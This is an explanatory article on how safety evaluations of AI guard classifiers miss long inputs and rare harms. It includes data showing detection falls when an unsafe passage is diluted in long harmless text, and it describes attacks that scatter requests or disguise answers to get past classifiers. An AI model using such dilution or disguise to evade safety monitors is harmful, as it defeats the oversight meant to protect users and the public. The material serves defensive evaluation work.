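# Input-length and rare-case coverage in safety evaluations of AI classifiers

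## What a safety classifier does and what an evaluation of it claims

A safety classifier is a model, or part of one, that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) run safety classifiers alongside those models to keep them from helping with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Training the language model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough on its own, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal. When the classifier flags text, the system may refuse, stop the answer partway through, hand the request to a less capable model or call in a human reviewer.

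An evaluation of a safety classifier tests it on examples whose correct labels are already known. The evaluator counts the mistakes and infers how well the classifier will work in deployment. That inference can be wrong even when the counts are right. Test examples tend to be short, and *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) describes current classifiers as trained and evaluated almost exclusively on short text. Deployed classifiers also receive long documents, long conversations, rare harms and deliberate attacks.

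### Where the classifier sits

Language models process text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, about a million for Gemini. A classifier that screens inputs to such a model may have to classify anything from a one-line question to several software projects pasted end to end.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Some output classifiers see only the answer, which is a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past an earlier Anthropic system, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. One kind scattered a harmful request across a larger harmless text. The other led the model to disguise its answer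 so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The Anthropic team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers (people who attack a system at its owner's invitation) then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a rate on. The new safeguard cost about 50% more to run.

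A safety classifier's input often includes more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the classifiers check every request, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. Text the user never wrote can therefore trigger a block. A test set made only of typed messages leaves out this material, which accounts for much of the input's length.

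### The main kinds

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to act as a safety classifier. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are well-known families. Some newer guard models apply a written policy supplied by the operator, who can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) presents two such models and describes their limits. They can still do worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, and they take too much time and compute to run easily on all of a platform's content.

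At the cheap end is the activation probe. While a language model processes a text it computes, for each token, long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned set of weights $w$ and averages over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The formula may also work poorly on long inputs, because one harmful sentence among a thousand harmless ones contributes very little to an average.

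A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that is told to judge the text but has no special training for the task. The Google DeepMind team used Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, with one fixed prompt. The model returns a verdict rather than a score.

Large services combine these kinds in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every input and sends some of them to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that treats an input as safe if its probe score is below a lower limit, treats it as unsafe if the score is above an upper limit, and sends the rest to the prompted language model. When it sent about 8% of inputs to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. Anthropic's production system sends about 5.5% of traffic from a probe to a guard model and then combines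 their scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of shadow running on live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, followed by a slower model that checks them against a detailed policy. For higher-risk uses, activation-based classifiers can also pause an answer midway while a separate check runs.

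A cascade cannot catch an unsafe input once its first stage, a low-compute probe, has passed it as safe. The more compute-intensive second stage may do very well when tested alone and still contribute nothing on long inputs if the probe fails on them, so the evaluator has to test the whole cascade.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Moving the threshold to flag more unsafe items also flags more safe ones. Qwen3Guard gives the operator a similar choice through a middle label, "controversial", which can count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). When Chen and colleagues tested one version on one set of 256-word texts, the strict setting flagged 87.9% of unsafe items and 15.3% of safe ones, while the loose setting flagged 56.5% and 3.6%.

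The standard measures come from four counts: unsafe items flagged (true positives, TP), unsafe items passed (false negatives, FN), safe items flagged (false positives, FP) and safe items passed (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe items that the classifier flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe items that it passes as safe |
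| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe items that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are right |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | a combined score, high only when precision and recall both are |

Metric names vary between papers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses "power" for recall and "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues report "safe recall", which is one minus the false positive rate.

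An evaluation should report recall together with the false positive rate, and measure both on the same kind of input, because a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the Google DeepMind tests on very long prompts, a probe that averaged over tokens flagged only 0.5% of the harmless prompts but missed 99.1% of the attacks. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

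### When unsafe inputs are rare

Recall looks only at unsafe items and the false positive rate only at safe ones, so neither depends on how common unsafe items are. Precision does. Write $b$ for the base rate (the share of all deployed inputs that are in fact unsafe), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

a formula that *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) applies to human auditors and that holds for any detector.

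Take a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and give it a million inputs of which 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. There are 100 unsafe inputs, and it catches 90. There are 999,900 safe inputs, and it flags about 1,000 of them. Of roughly 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or about 8%. The same classifier at other base rates gives very different results:

| Base rate | Unsafe inputs per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
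|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

One in 10,000 is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rate also depends on the unit, since the estimate for weekly users is 0.07%, seven times as high as for messages.

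Some summary scores hide the effect of the base rate. ROC AUC, a common one, measures how well a classifier's scores rank unsafe items above safe ones across all thresholds, and it doesn't change with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes that point and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with the assumed rate stated. F1 does depend on the test set's base rate, because it is calculated partly from precision. The classifier in the example would have an F1 of about 95% on a test of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, but about 15% on the million deployed inputs. OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard on a public moderation set. Readers can compare that figure with another model's F1 on the same set, but can't assume it would hold for a service with a different mix of safe and unsafe inputs.

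Whether 8% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing eleven harmless requests for each harmful one caught burdens users far more than sending the same requests to a second classifier. Developers mostly respond by first fixing the false positive rate at a very low level. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues, when choosing thresholds, weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Once the false positive rate is fixed, any weakness in the classifier appears as lower recall, and an evaluation that leaves out the inputs where recall is worst will overstate it.

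### What carries a test result over to deployment

Published results often include only recall. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports an overall recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity for its misuse monitor. The test examples were deliberately hard: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet observed in use. The percentages measure recall on those examples and may well understate it on plainer harmful requests. They don't measure how many of the monitor's flags are correct.

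To generalize from a test set to deployment, an evaluator needs three further things: enough tests, test inputs that resemble those in deployment, and success that extends beyond the exact wordings tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls these statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalization. Kaur discusses tests of what language models produce, but the argument also applies to classifiers, where the failure is a missed item instead of a harmful answer. All three depend on coverage, which is the part of the deployment distribution (the mix of inputs in real use) that the test set samples, by length, type of harm, language, format and attack.

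A classifier that handles 520 test prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies to the test set as a whole. If only ten of the prompts are long, the evaluator has run just ten tests of long inputs, and if none concerns a particular rare harm, the evaluator has not tested for that harm at all. Overall recall does not reveal these gaps, because missing all ten long inputs would lower it by less than two percentage points.

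Adding more prompts of the same kind does not make a test set more like deployment. Kaur explains why with a simple case in which every failure occurs on inputs that are rare in the test set but common in real use. A clean test result is then compatible with almost any failure rate in use, unless the evaluator has grounds for linking the two distributions. Long inputs are one such group, since average unsafe recall in tests by Chen and colleagues fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Testing more short prompts would have made the 76.0% estimate more precise without revealing this drop.

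A classifier's alarm threshold also depends on the examples used to set it. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate a threshold so that the false alarm rate provably stays under a chosen limit, but the proof assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as any step of a conversation crosses the threshold, so a longer conversation has more chances to set off a false alarm. A threshold calibrated on short conversations is therefore not guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate under the limit on long ones.

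Rare harms make it hard for a test set to both resemble real traffic and contain enough cases to measure. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 10,000 inputs will contain one case on average, which is far too few to estimate how often the classifier misses that harm. A test set built by hand can contain hundreds of cases, but its overall error rate no longer describes ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own hard test sets. An evaluator can solve this by reporting results separately for each input length and type of harm, then weighting them by their share of traffic, if those shares are known.

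A classifier can also pass a test by recognising familiar phrasing. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the team's selected probe each missed 8.58% of short, plainly worded cyberattack requests. The researchers then had another model rewrite such requests as parts of a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten requests and the probe missed 42.5%. Tests without long inputs leave a similar gap, because a classifier that recognises a harmful request on its own may not recognise the same words in the middle of a report. For rare harms, evaluators may know only a handful of wordings, and testing a hundred variations on them adds little to testing the originals.

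Surface resemblance also causes classifiers to flag safe inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 25.5% of hard negatives, which are safe inputs that closely resemble unsafe ones. The hard negatives in this test were legitimate cybersecurity questions, such as a request to explain how a past breach happened. A test set whose only safe inputs were ordinary prompts would have missed this weakness.

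## Comparing the test set with the inputs the classifier will meet

An evaluator can check coverage before running the classifier. They first write down which inputs the claim covers, precisely enough that a second person could sort real inputs into covered and not covered. They then count the test items of each kind.

The claim that a classifier "detects requests for help with cyberattacks" is too vague to compare with a test set. A usable claim would be that it "flags at least 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, in English or Spanish, whether the user types them, works up to them over a conversation or puts them in an uploaded file of up to 200,000 words". The evaluator then needs some test items that match each phrase in the claim.

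The properties to count are length, number of turns (exchanges between the user and the model), type of harm, language, format and attack. A table that crossed all six would be unmanageable, since even five bands of length, three of turns, ten types of harm, five languages, four formats and five kinds of attack make 15,000 cells. Counting each property separately and then crossing the few that are likely to cause trouble together is more practical. Here is an invented example for the claim above, with 1,000 unsafe items. The first four columns of counts cover English items.

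| Words in the whole input | Typed message, plain | Typed message, disguised | Conversation of 5+ turns | Uploaded file | Spanish, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 520 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 100–999 | 130 | 110 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The items fill 7 of the 20 cells. If the classifier caught 95% of the items, the evaluator would have good evidence about short typed messages in English, a little about conversations, and none about uploaded files. For each empty cell, the evaluator should either write new items or narrow the claim.

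Input length should cover everything the classifier reads, including earlier turns and attached files, not just the latest message. Safe items also need their own table, because the false positive rate can vary from cell to cell as much as recall does.

### What public test sets contain

Chen and colleagues list the size and average length of 19 benchmarks for guard models. These are eight of them, by length of prompt:

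| Benchmark | Prompts | Share unsafe | Mean words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 446 | 44% | 8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 11 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 100% | 26 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 7% | 28 |
| HarmBench | 320 | 100% | 65 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 75 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 111 |
| S-Eval | 110,000 | 100% | 182 |

S-Eval has the highest mean prompt length of any benchmark on the full list. Model responses are longer, with a mean of 810 words in the longest set, which tests the output of reasoning models. A set can include a few very long items, but its mean limits how many. The prompts in WildGuardTest total about 128,000 words, so at most 12 of them can be 10,000 words or longer.

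Half of the sets in the table have no safe prompts, so they can't be used to measure false positives. The sets also cover types of harm unevenly. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the eight categories in the OpenAI Moderation set are all forms of sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, so a classifier could score perfectly on it without having been given a request about malware.

Tests of language models have also used short prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red-teamers. The prompts averaged 290 characters, or about 50 words, with a standard deviation of 418 characters. For simplicity, Scale limited each attack to a single message. Prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters drew harmful answers most often. Length may not have been the cause, since attacks that set up a fictional scene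 need more words than direct requests. Still, a test set with few prompts of that length would have had few of the most effective attacks.

A large test set can still cover a narrow range of inputs. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples from four datasets. One dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, supplied 85% of the samples and all of the safe ones. Its labels come from an automatic toxicity score, and anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The two adversarial datasets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, together supplied 257 samples, or 0.3%. The test was in English and covered only prompts. The researchers also excluded cybercrime, weapons and terrorism because their taxonomy classifies these as security topics rather than safety topics.

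The overall scores therefore mostly measure how well each model agrees with one toxicity score. Qwen Guard came first with 84% recall. It caught all of the HarmBench items but only 55% of the StrongREJECT ones. Missing every StrongREJECT item would have lowered its overall recall by less than half a percentage point. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard came second to last with 25% recall, yet it caught 84% of unsafe items in Chen and colleagues' 256-word texts. Some of the difference may come from the policies the two teams gave it to apply. Whatever the cause, an operator could not use either number to predict how the model would perform on other inputs.

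### What users send

Public chat logs give some idea of what a test set should resemble. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a million conversations collected by offering free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. User messages have a mean length of 296 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,609, which suggests that a small number of them are very long. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about the same size, the mean is 70 tokens and the standard deviation is 143. A test set matched to the message lengths in one of these logs would be a poor match for the other.

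Conversations also vary in length. About 41% of those in WildChat have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median conversation length of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity. The means are much higher, at 11.2 for Gemini and 7.5 for ChatGPT, because a few conversations are very long.

Companion chatbots have the longest tail of conversation lengths. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) gives the lengths of 531,044 conversations on the Chai platform on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (over 6,000) had more than 500. The tail roughly follows a power law with a slope of −1.8, and the mean of such a distribution doesn't converge, however large the sample. The researchers therefore computed their averages only from conversations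 of at most 100 messages. That cutoff makes sense for measuring engagement, but someone testing a safety classifier needs the longer conversations too, and should ask operators for percentiles rather than a mean.

Comparing such figures requires checking their units first. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8 turns in its own data and 2 in WildChat. It seems to count each message as a turn, because its share of two-turn conversations in WildChat is about the same as Zhao and colleagues' share of single exchanges. If so, eight turns would be four exchanges. The *ThoughtTrace* participants were also recruited for the study and had ten minutes for each task, which may have affected how long they talked.

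Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, so an English-only test set leaves out nearly half of them. The log is less useful for covering types of harm. At least one of two automatic tools flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic, but by one tool's count 89% of the toxic turns were sexual, so examples of rare harms have to come from another source. WildChat was also collected from a free chat page in 2023 and 2024, which makes it a poor guide to the length of inputs in a service where the model reads files and search results.

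### How far two benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur measured the distance between test prompts and real ones directly, using AdvBench (a set of 520 harmful requests), HarmBench and 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The comparison used two ways of turning a prompt into a list of numbers. The first counts words, giving more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection. The second uses a small neural network that assigns similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. Averaging the similarity between pairs of prompts gives these results, on a scale where identical texts score 1:

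| Pairs compared | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

So benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to what users typed. Kaur also measured the distance between whole distributions in two standard ways and found that the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Adding the second benchmark to the first therefore doesn't bring the test set noticeably closer to ordinary use.

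Kaur accepts that one would expect a collection of harmful requests to differ from ordinary chat, where people mostly ask for help with writing and code. The LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, which is only part of what a deployed system receives, so a benchmark could differ greatly from them and still resemble real attacks. As far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attack traffic to check this against. WildChat contains some attacks, and its seven most prominent jailbreak prompts occur 9,845 times. But these are only seven distinct texts, which users copied from the internet, and several of them, judging by their names, are for producing erotica.

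The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that the false positive rate on safe items from sources like these benchmarks is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic. To assess recall, an evaluator would need separate comparisons with real harmful requests and with attacks. Under Kaur's proposed reporting template, evaluators report the distance to each part of the deployment mix separately.

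### What happens on unfamiliar datasets

A difference between test inputs and real ones matters only if it changes how well the classifier works. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with activation probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 samples. The datasets include jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and several kinds of harmless text.

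Fomin first evaluated the probes in the usual way, by shuffling all the samples together, training on four fifths, testing on the remaining fifth and repeating until every sample had been tested. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached a ROC AUC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one held out, and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the share of malicious and harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

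Leaving related examples out of the training data affected some datasets much more than others. On harmless business emails from the company Enron, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. On a set of attempts to extract a password, the share of attacks missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On a third dataset, accuracy fell by barely a point. It's hard to know in advance which of these datasets a new deployment will resemble. Results also differed between models. With the same method, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of hidden instructions, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

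A random split hides all of this because it puts samples from every dataset in both the training and test sets. Suppose all the emails in a collection are harmless and all the role-play prompts are malicious. A classifier could learn "emails are safe, role-play is unsafe" and get every test item right, because the test items come from the same sources. In use, it would mark an email containing a malicious instruction as safe. Eleven of the datasets in Fomin's test are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier that Fomin trained to guess which dataset a sample came from was right 96.6% of the time, so the samples contain the information needed for this shortcut.

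The same argument applies to length. If a dataset has no long prompts, a test set drawn as a random fifth of it has none either, so reshuffling the data will not show how the classifier handles them.

It is less clear whether the probes fail *because* of such shortcuts. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed. A gap of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy also remained on datasets that mix harmful and harmless samples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found more direct evidence from controlled experiments, in which probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness.

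The problem has also been hard to fix. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalize, and the best gained 0.7 points. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and read the probe at that instruction. This raised the average AUC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. However, some large changes on individual datasets didn't show up in the averages. A different instruction, which only asked the model to read carefully, left Llama's average almost unchanged while the AUC on one dataset dropped from 83 to 63.

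Guard models that someone else has already trained can't be retrained with one dataset missing, but an evaluator can test them on material outside their usual range. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, did so for 19 guard models and moderation services. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, had language models write examples that break each rule, and then made harmless versions on the same topics. The examples come as statements, questions, instructions and conversations, some with attacks added, so the dataset fills many cells of a coverage table by design. Recall for four of the 19 varied widely:

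| Recall (%) | Messaging | Data protection | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 90.2 | 77.1 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Some of these are differences of policy more than failures of recognition. A service built to catch hate and violence has no reason to flag a breach of financial regulations. But it will still miss those breaches for an operator who needs them caught, so the distinction matters more for improving the classifier than for deciding whether to rely on it. High recall can also mislead. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall on law, 86.6%, but its F1 of 62.2% implies that around half its flags were wrong, which is no better than guessing on a balanced test set.

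In *Safety-Flag*, Hu takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, to avoid the lopsided mixture of the 79,331-sample test. On the same items, four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, but several missed more harmful items outside the areas their documentation covers. Hu also reports that dropping any one benchmark leaves the ranking of the general-purpose models unchanged. This is a weaker check than Fomin's because it removes a benchmark from the average, not from any model's training data. Equal shares are also only a convenient choice, so operators still need to weight the seven results by their real traffic.

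### When the real inputs are private

Outside evaluators usually can't sample real inputs, because chatbot conversations can contain medical details, passwords and company documents. Operators can see their own traffic but often can't share it, though there are partial workarounds.

The easiest way to make this comparison possible is for operators to publish how long their inputs are. The Chai figures show that a company can do this for half a million conversations without revealing their text. But a length distribution doesn't show whether the long inputs are novels, code or arguments with a chatbot. Operators could also publish the share of traffic in each cell of a coverage table, merging any cells small enough to identify someone. Evaluators could then see how much traffic falls in the cells their test set leaves empty.

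Redacted samples preserve the text itself. WildChat's users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations before they could start. Zhao and colleagues then used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in at least ten languages, and replaced IP addresses with hashes. They acknowledge that someone might still link conversations by the same user. People who agree to publication may also use a chatbot differently from those who don't, and a company's confidential files are unlikely to appear in such a release.

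A third approach is to generate synthetic inputs that imitate real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 in which a language model played the customer. The simulated conversations were typically longer, with a median of 111 words of customer text against 19 in the real ones, and six user turns against three. But a fixed limit in the simulator kept every conversation to eight turns or fewer, while the longest 5% of real ones reached ten or more. The simulated set therefore lacked the very long conversations, which are the cases an evaluator most needs to add.

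An operator can catch such mismatches by comparing the synthetic and real distributions before using the synthetic set. Fomin's dataset-guessing classifier is a broader check. If a classifier can easily distinguish synthetic inputs from real ones, the imitation is poor. The operator can publish that result without releasing any conversations.

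## Measuring how detection changes with input length

An evaluator whose coverage table has no long inputs can make some by placing a short passage, already labeled unsafe, inside a long harmless text. If the classifier flags the passage alone but misses it in the longer text, the added text must have caused the miss. For their August 2026 study *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues built SafetyNIAH, a benchmark that applies this method at eight lengths. (NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack", the usual name for tests in which a model must find one item in a long text.) The benchmark's procedure is worth copying, with a few changes.

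### Building the test

The passages come from 17 public benchmarks for guard models. The team sampled prompts and responses separately, which gave 1,100 unsafe and 800 safe passages at each length. The filler comes from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut into chunks of at most 2,048 characters. The team scored every chunk with several guard models and dropped any chunk that at least one of them flagged. Without this step, a guard could flag an article about a massacre and be counted as detecting the inserted passage.

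The team filtered the filler text with some of the same guards it later tested. Those guards had already classified the filler as safe, so false alarms are rarer than they would be on unfiltered text. The filtering may also make the guards more likely to classify the combined text as safe. An evaluator can avoid this problem by screening the filler with a classifier that is not under test.

The team then varied three things:

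- **Length:** 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768 words in total.
- **Position:** the passage sits at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end.
- **Filler:** random chunks, or the chunks most similar in meaning to the passage.

Each passage appears once in random filler and once in related filler, at the same length and position. That makes 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe items per length, and 30,400 items across all lengths.

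The team sampled passages separately for each length, so small differences between neighbouring lengths may come from the passages rather than the length. Using the same passages at every length would be better. *MINE* (2026) does this for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Its benchmark expands 694 short cases to about 4,000 words each, so every long case has a matching short version.

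Before running any such test, the evaluator should find out how much of the input the classifier reads. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard designed for inputs of up to 256 tokens. In one of its datasets, a reference passage comes first and the question and answer to be checked come last. The 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, and in all longer ones. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, has a limit of 512 tokens. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares it with ServiceNow's own guard model by splitting long inputs into overlapping pieces and taking the highest score. Truncating the inputs would mostly have measured how often the unsafe part fell after the cut.

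### Results for 15 guard configurations

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, appear twice because they have a strict and a loose setting. This is the percentage of unsafe items that each flagged:

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 14.8 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 39.3 |
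| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (loose) | 51.5 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 43.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (loose) | 56.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 46.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 48.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 51.6 |
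| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.0 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 61.2 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.2 | 23.5 | 19.8 | 14.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 84.6 | 68.7 | 27.5 | 18.4 | 66.2 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 86.3 |

The mean loss is 50.1 points. At 256 words, WildGuard does slightly better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but at 32,768 words it flags 2 of the 2,200 unsafe items while GPT-OSS-Safeguard flags over 1,500. A test on short inputs would therefore have given the wrong ranking of these two guards for screening long documents.

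Counting the points lost can understate the decline for guards that start with low scores. ShieldGemma lost only 41.5 points because it started at 41.5 and fell to zero. Its base model, Gemma 2, has a context window of 8,192 tokens, so the two longest inputs don't fit, which may explain its zero scores.

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. Nemotron Guard V2 rises from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Nemotron Guard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also recover slightly between the last two lengths, although for Llama Guard 4 the difference is only seven items out of 2,200. An evaluator who tests only the shortest and longest inputs would miss the length at which Nemotron Guard V2 does worst.

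False positives changed much less, with the share of safe items passed as safe rising by 1.3 points on average. Eleven of the 15 configurations flagged fewer safe items at 32,768 words than at 256, so they had become less likely to flag anything. The other four flagged more, and these were the guards that often failed to give a readable verdict. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs were unparseable, as were 36.0% of Nemotron Guard V3's, 7.5% of Nemotron Guard V2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's.

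The team scored each unparseable output as a wrong answer, but a deployed system has to act on it, for example by blocking the input or letting it through. Blocking would turn some of WildGuard's misses into catches but would also block many harmless documents. Letting the input through would remove the false alarms that came from unparseable outputs but leave the misses. An evaluation should therefore report unparseable outputs separately and state how the operator's system handles them.

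The unsafe passage's position mattered more as inputs grew. Recall was higher for passages at either end of a prompt than for those in the middle, by 6.7 points in 256-word prompts and 30.9 points in 16,384-word prompts. The advantage of the end then shrank, as recall for passages at the very end of a prompt fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. In responses, the guards did best when the passage came first. So a test that always appends the unsafe passage to the end could overstate recall at one length and be about right at another.

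Related filler made the passages easier to detect than random filler did, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on the same topic keeps the guard sensitive to risk.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the input longer and also reduces the share of it that is unsafe (dilution). To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of 8,800 items in which they repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole input. These inputs grow just as long, but the unsafe share stays at 100%.

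| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Passage repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

The filler row averages the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. Over all 15 configurations, recall falls from 73.1% to 23.0%. If the 17.9 points lost under repetition measure the effect of length alone, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two thirds of the loss. Consistent with a dilution effect, the guards flagged 73.7% of prompts when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, compared with 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

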